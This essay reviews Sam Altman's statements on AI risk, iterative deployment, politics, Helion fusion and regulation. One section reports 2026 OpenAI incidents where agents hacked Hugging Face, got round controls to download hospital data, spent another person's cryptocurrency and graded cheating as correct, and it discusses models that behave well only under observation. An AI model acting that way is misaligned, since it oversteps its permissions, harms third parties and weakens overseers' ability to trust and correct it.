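Tyrangiel asked Altman whether his sense of the dangers had changed. Altman said it had not changed much, in an answer that Zvi quotes in full. He still expected serious or potentially serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and "bio stuff", meaning AI that helps people break into computers or make biological weapons. He found the long-term risks of a system with "incredible capability" hard to imagine precisely. He thought the risks were real, but that the "only way to appropriately address them" was to release products and learn from them.

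Altman's answer is short, given that he wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Zvi wrote that "the silence is deafening". He thought someone who says he knows how to build AGI should have more to say when asked directly about the danger.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the argument for releasing AI systems in steps, which the company calls iterative deployment. If AGI arrived in one sudden jump, lessons from today's weak systems would not help much, and the best a lab could do would be to practise extreme caution with them. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it held back a language model called GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The company now thinks that progress is continuous, with each system only somewhat more capable than the last. If so, developers can use what they learn from the current system's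 faults to build the next one, users discover abuses that the lab hadn't thought of, and everyone else has time to adapt.

Brockman had made a similar case in April 2023, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023). He argued that people's predictions about AI can be wrong without their noticing, so the technology needs "early and frequent contact with reality". He even suggested releasing a model at successive stages of its training, to keep each step small. Altman similarly said, in *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, that the alternative would be to "drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once".

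Zvi guesses that gradual release has so far been good for safety on balance, even though it drives the race between companies and lets people get used to each step without noticing how much has changed overall. But he rejects the idea that OpenAI can make a superintelligent system safe mainly by reacting to the problems it sees in current systems.

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it. A company can apologise for a chatbot that insults its users and fix it, but there may be no second attempt after a model helps someone start a pandemic or escapes its makers' control. The first model able to do either will be new, so all the lessons from earlier releases will have come from models that couldn't.

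Misuse seems likely to cause small failures before large ones, giving warning, because a clumsy attack usually comes before a skilled one. Such warning is less likely from a system that behaves well while it is weak and under observation. People would wrongly take its good record as evidence that it would stay safe once it was more powerful or unobserved.

OpenAI concedes part of this, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It says it may have to test some systems in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools those systems develop. This policy is more careful than the one Altman described to Tyrangiel. Zvi worries that the company has drawn too simple a lesson from GPT-2. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* he writes that if people conclude only that OpenAI "looked silly", without understanding why holding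 the model back was a mistake, "we are in so so much trouble".

### How OpenAI has applied it

Altman was right about which short-term risks would come first. In July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can use a computer, as "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model might give real help to a novice trying to make a known biological threat. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) explains that this was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. OpenAI took the same step for cybersecurity in February 2026, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In both cases, the company tested the model and added safeguards before release. These were good decisions, and they show that OpenAI could do something useful about a danger besides releasing the product.

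OpenAI had fewer people thinking about the long-term risks that Altman found hard to imagine. Rosie Campbell, who worked on its AGI Readiness team, testified for Musk in May 2026. Piedmont Exedra reports her saying that the company told her at the end of 2024, shortly before Altman's interview came out, that it was dissolving her team. It had also disbanded Leike's old group, the Superalignment team, after both of its leaders left. Both teams had been responsible for thinking about those risks. Campbell could have looked for another job at OpenAI but saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She told the court that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did that work. However, Musk's side chose her as a witness, and closing a team doesn't end all of its research.

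Learning from releases also requires some control over what gets released. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times, in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024), that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without first getting the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Microsoft made the decision, but it shared the board with OpenAI, and Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo suggests that Altman could also be careless about getting the board's approval.

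The strongest evidence for Altman's view came in 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the company then began publishing reports of its agents' misbehaviour. It had published 19 by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after getting round the controls that had blocked it. The question of whether this was ethical had appeared several times in its written reasoning. In another, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and spent from it to finish a task, having reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

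A defender of iterative deployment can point out that nobody died and that OpenAI learned from experience, as promised. It published the cases, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring.

But OpenAI learned slowly. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and the company typically found or disclosed them months later. It also didn't learn by releasing products. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that the six cases OpenAI published in September involved unreleased models in training and evaluation. If a model can get into someone else's website before release, a policy about when to release products can't prevent it.

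The training may have made things worse. OpenAI uses other AI models to grade its agents' work, and in the hospital case the grader marked some of the offending answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, argues that when a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards it and so makes it more likely next time. In the most recent case, from October, the grader tried to file fraudulent reports.

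Altman's position seems to have changed. In September 2026 he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI goes, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). At the Semafor event in November he said that OpenAI could have gone further in letting AI improve itself, but had slowed down because it couldn't yet guarantee that this was safe. That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with what he told Tyrangiel, because slowing down would achieve nothing if shipping were the only way to deal with the risks.

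## Trump, Musk and what Altman wanted from government

Altman did not think Musk would abuse his political power to "mess with a business competitor", as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says Elon Musk won't abuse his political power*. "I genuinely don't", Altman said, but added that he might be wrong. His prediction lasted less than five months. When the interview came out, Musk had just helped Trump win the election and was about to become one of his closest advisers. Musk was also suing OpenAI and running a competitor, xAI. Altman expected the lawsuits to continue.

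Altman had said much the same, with the same hedge, at a New York Times conference on 4 December 2024. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says it would be 'profoundly un-American'* (2024), he thought Musk would not use political power to hurt competitors, and that people would not tolerate it if Musk did.

In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners, including the Emirati company G42, were finishing a deal to build a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which Trump was about to promote on a tour of the Gulf. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Musk had tried to block the deal unless it included xAI (reprinted by iTiger as *Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal*). The central allegation, as Barchart summarises it, is that Musk warned G42 and others that the American government would not approve the project without xAI. The Independent's *Musk tried to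 block massive Trump-backed Mideast AI deal* suggests that this explains why Musk suddenly turned up at Trump's meeting with Saudi officials on the same tour.

CNBC cited its own source in a story that Newsio reposted as *Musk Altman AI rivalry is complicating Trump's dealmaking in Middle East* (2025). According to that source, Musk had argued that Trump would not approve the deal, and the row delayed the announcement by several days. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, sent CNBC a statement about the agreement that did not mention Musk.

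The deal certainly went ahead without xAI, but the account of what Musk said comes from anonymous sources. In public, he objected to OpenAI's data-centre plans on the grounds that their backers didn't have the money, and he did not respond when Fortune asked him in January about Altman's prediction. Asking for a place in a deal is ordinary business. Telling the partners that the president would stop them unless xAI was included would be an abuse of power, although Musk could have meant even that as a forecast. But the partners could hardly tell a forecast from a threat when it came from the president's own adviser.

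Altman had no such doubts. On OpenAI's podcast in June 2025, he recalled his prediction and said, "I regret to say that I was wrong on that". OpenAI was a party to the deal, so he probably knew more than the newspapers, but he was also Musk's opponent in court. In the remarks Barchart quotes, he did not describe what Musk had done. He was grateful that the administration had "stuck up to that kind of behavior". If the reports are accurate, he misjudged Musk but was right that other people would not let Musk get away with it.

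### The inauguration gift and Stargate

Altman had given $1 million of his own money to Trump's inauguration fund. He explained to Tyrangiel, "He's the president of the United States. I support any president." Keegan points out that Altman gave nothing to Biden's inauguration.

That makes the explanation hard to accept as it stands. A better one is that Altman's needs had changed. In January 2021 OpenAI was a research lab that wanted little from a president. By 2025 it wanted power plants and data centres, and Musk, its most determined enemy, had influence with the president. Altman came close to saying so. He told Tyrangiel that AI had to "transcend any political issues" and that it was important to get AGI right if it was going to arrive during Trump's term. Hetzner took this to mean that Altman wanted to gain access to the administration.

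Tyrangiel thought praising the president was a sound strategy against Musk. An early test came on 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration, when Trump stood with Altman at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to build AI data centres across the United States. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX promised $100 billion at first and $500 billion over four years, according to Fortune (2025). MGX had also invested in xAI a month earlier. Musk was in the White House complex that day, and the Journal reported that the announcement blindsided him.

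Musk attacked Stargate on X within a day of its announcement, writing that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Altman replied that Musk was wrong, "as you surely know", and hoped that in his new role Musk would mostly put the country ahead of his companies. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman has 'changed his perspective' on Trump*, noted that others also doubted the funding because SoftBank had only about $30 billion in cash. Altman said later that the money was not "sitting in a bank account" but that the partners would spend it over several years. Both men could have been right, since SoftBank could have had less than $10 billion secured in January and still raised the rest by the time it was needed.

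During the same exchange, Altman posted that watching Trump more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him". He said he wished he had done more of his own thinking before, and that he expected Trump to be "incredible for the country in many ways". Musk responded by bringing up Altman's old posts against Trump. Altman may have been sincere, but he was writing just after Trump had promoted OpenAI's largest project, and while Musk, Trump's friend, was attacking it.

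If Altman praised Trump to win the administration's support, he got it. Leavitt told Americans to take the word of Trump and the chief executives over Musk's, and in May the administration let the Abu Dhabi deal through. It is harder to say how much the praise helped. Trump had called Stargate the largest AI infrastructure project in history "by far", so he had his own reasons for not wanting Musk to spoil it.

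### Building, chips and fusion

When Tyrangiel asked what the new administration could do for AI in 2025, Altman called for infrastructure built in the United States. According to Asia Business Daily, he agreed with Trump that it had become very hard to build anything there, including power plants and data centres. He understood how bureaucracy accumulates, but he thought it was getting in the way of American leadership in AI. He also criticised the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises US chip factories.

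Data centres need a lot of electricity, and Altman's preferred way to supply it without harming the climate was nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. He wanted the government to permit fusion reactors quickly. He expected experiments to produce net energy soon, followed by several years of work on reliability, factories and regulatory approval. He thought a company called Helion would soon show that fusion works.

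Altman has been one of Helion's most important backers, though Asia Business Daily wrongly calls him a co-founder. GeekWire reports that he recruited the company into Y Combinator, became Helion's chairman in 2015, and invested $375 million of his own money in it in 2021.

Helion's machine is a long tube that forms a ring of plasma at each end and fires the two rings at each other at up to 1.6 million kilometres an hour. Plasma is gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. The rings merge in the middle, and magnets squeeze them until some of the fuel fuses. As the plasma expands, it pushes against the magnetic field, which drives a current through the coils around the tube. Most other fusion designs use the heat to boil water and turn a turbine.

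This design is attractive because fusion needs to supply little energy for the machine to break even. Polaris, Helion's latest prototype, can put about 50 megajoules into each pulse. If Helion recovers 95% of that, as it says it can, fusion would need to supply only about 2.5 megajoules of electricity. If it recovers 85%, fusion would need to supply three times as much.

Polaris reached 150 million degrees Celsius in early 2026 and, according to Helion, was the first privately built machine to fuse deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen that are easiest to fuse. But Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* reported that no published result shows Polaris has made more electricity than it used. Helion had once promised to reach that point in 2024.

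Helion has since dropped the promise. Its *Converting fusion energy into electricity* explains that the word "net" was not as clear as the company had intended, and that the company now aims for Polaris to turn a portion of its fusion energy into electricity. That is much easier, since a machine could do it while using far more electricity than it makes. The page still describes even this as a goal.

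Helion's first power plant, Orion, is under construction in Washington state and is supposed to supply 50 megawatts to Microsoft. Neuhauser (2026) found in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that Helion had removed from its website a forecast that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. Helion now says only that the plant will "begin initial operations" that year. An executive told a conference in the summer of 2026 that "in no universe" would the plant reach 50 megawatts in 2028.

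Some physicists doubt the design can work at all. John Slough, whose research led to Helion but who has since split with the company, thinks that smashing the rings together so fast makes them unstable, so they fall apart before enough fuel has fused. A group led by Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, disputes Helion's assumption that the charged atoms in the plasma can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Timothée Nicolas, a French physicist, told Neuhauser that the company's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he admits he is pessimistic about fusion companies in general.

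Helion answers all of them in roughly the same way, saying that each pulse is over before the trouble can develop. That could be true, but outsiders can't easily check because the company publishes very little about how its plasma performs. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that this makes it hard to assess where Helion is heading. Altman gave no date for his forecast, so nobody can call it false, but almost two years later Helion has not shown what he expected it to show soon.

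### What Altman stood to gain

Faster permits for fusion would help the climate if fusion works, and they would also benefit Altman. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial he confirmed that he owned about a third of Helion, a stake worth about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025. Investors have since valued the company at $15.5 billion, almost three times its previous valuation, so if he still owns nearly a third, his share is worth more than $4 billion on paper. He has no direct equity in OpenAI, but he held more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with it, mostly Helion, according to a court document described in Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

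Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and vouched for it as a good deal. Zilis, then a director, remembered a proposal to buy a large amount of energy from a company that had not shown it could produce any at scale. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7* reports that she called it "super out of left field" and said it gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. She also confirmed that Altman and Brockman, who both had a financial interest in Helion, had disclosed this to the board and did not vote.

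OpenAI signed an agreement with Helion in 2024 that gave it the chance to buy power in the future. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides". When Musk's lawyer asked what that meant, Altman said his recusal covered the decision to go ahead and the final approval of the terms. A second agreement followed in March 2026. Altman said he didn't know its details, and he left Helion's board that month. OpenAI has not yet bought or received any power from Helion.

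So Altman followed the usual rules, and there is no evidence that he hid his stake from the directors. But his recusal was narrow, covering only the decision and the final terms. He could still bring the idea to the board and recommend it, and a chief executive's recommendation carries weight even if he then leaves the room. He also acknowledged that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went on finding energy and computing power. He had been doing this while he chaired a company that hoped to sell energy. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee asked him for documents about how OpenAI handles such conflicts, and ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into OpenAI before it sells shares to the public.

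### Regulation

Tyrangiel described Altman as a supporter of regulation, and in 2023 he was. That May he told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to take a licence away from a company that broke its safety rules.

In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous for America's lead in AI if companies had to get the government's approval before releasing powerful models. He was already closer to this position in the January interview, between the two hearings, when his request to Trump was for less bureaucracy and he did not ask for a licensing agency.

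Even if the licences Altman proposed in 2023 were only for models much more powerful than those of the time, the models of 2025 were much more powerful, so by that standard the case for licensing had become stronger. It seems more likely that he had changed his mind about the drawbacks of licensing, or was adapting to a government that wanted to hear about competition with China, than that he was still applying the same standard. In 2026 he said that governments should have more power than AI companies. That principle is about who should have the last word, so someone could hold it while thinking that the government should use its power very little.

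In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

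If so, OpenAI now works under something like the system that Altman recommended in 2023 and warned against in 2025. The main difference is that he proposed an agency set up by Congress, with safety standards that every company would have to meet, while the government only made a request about GPT-5.6. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic suggests that the government had other ways to press it to comply.
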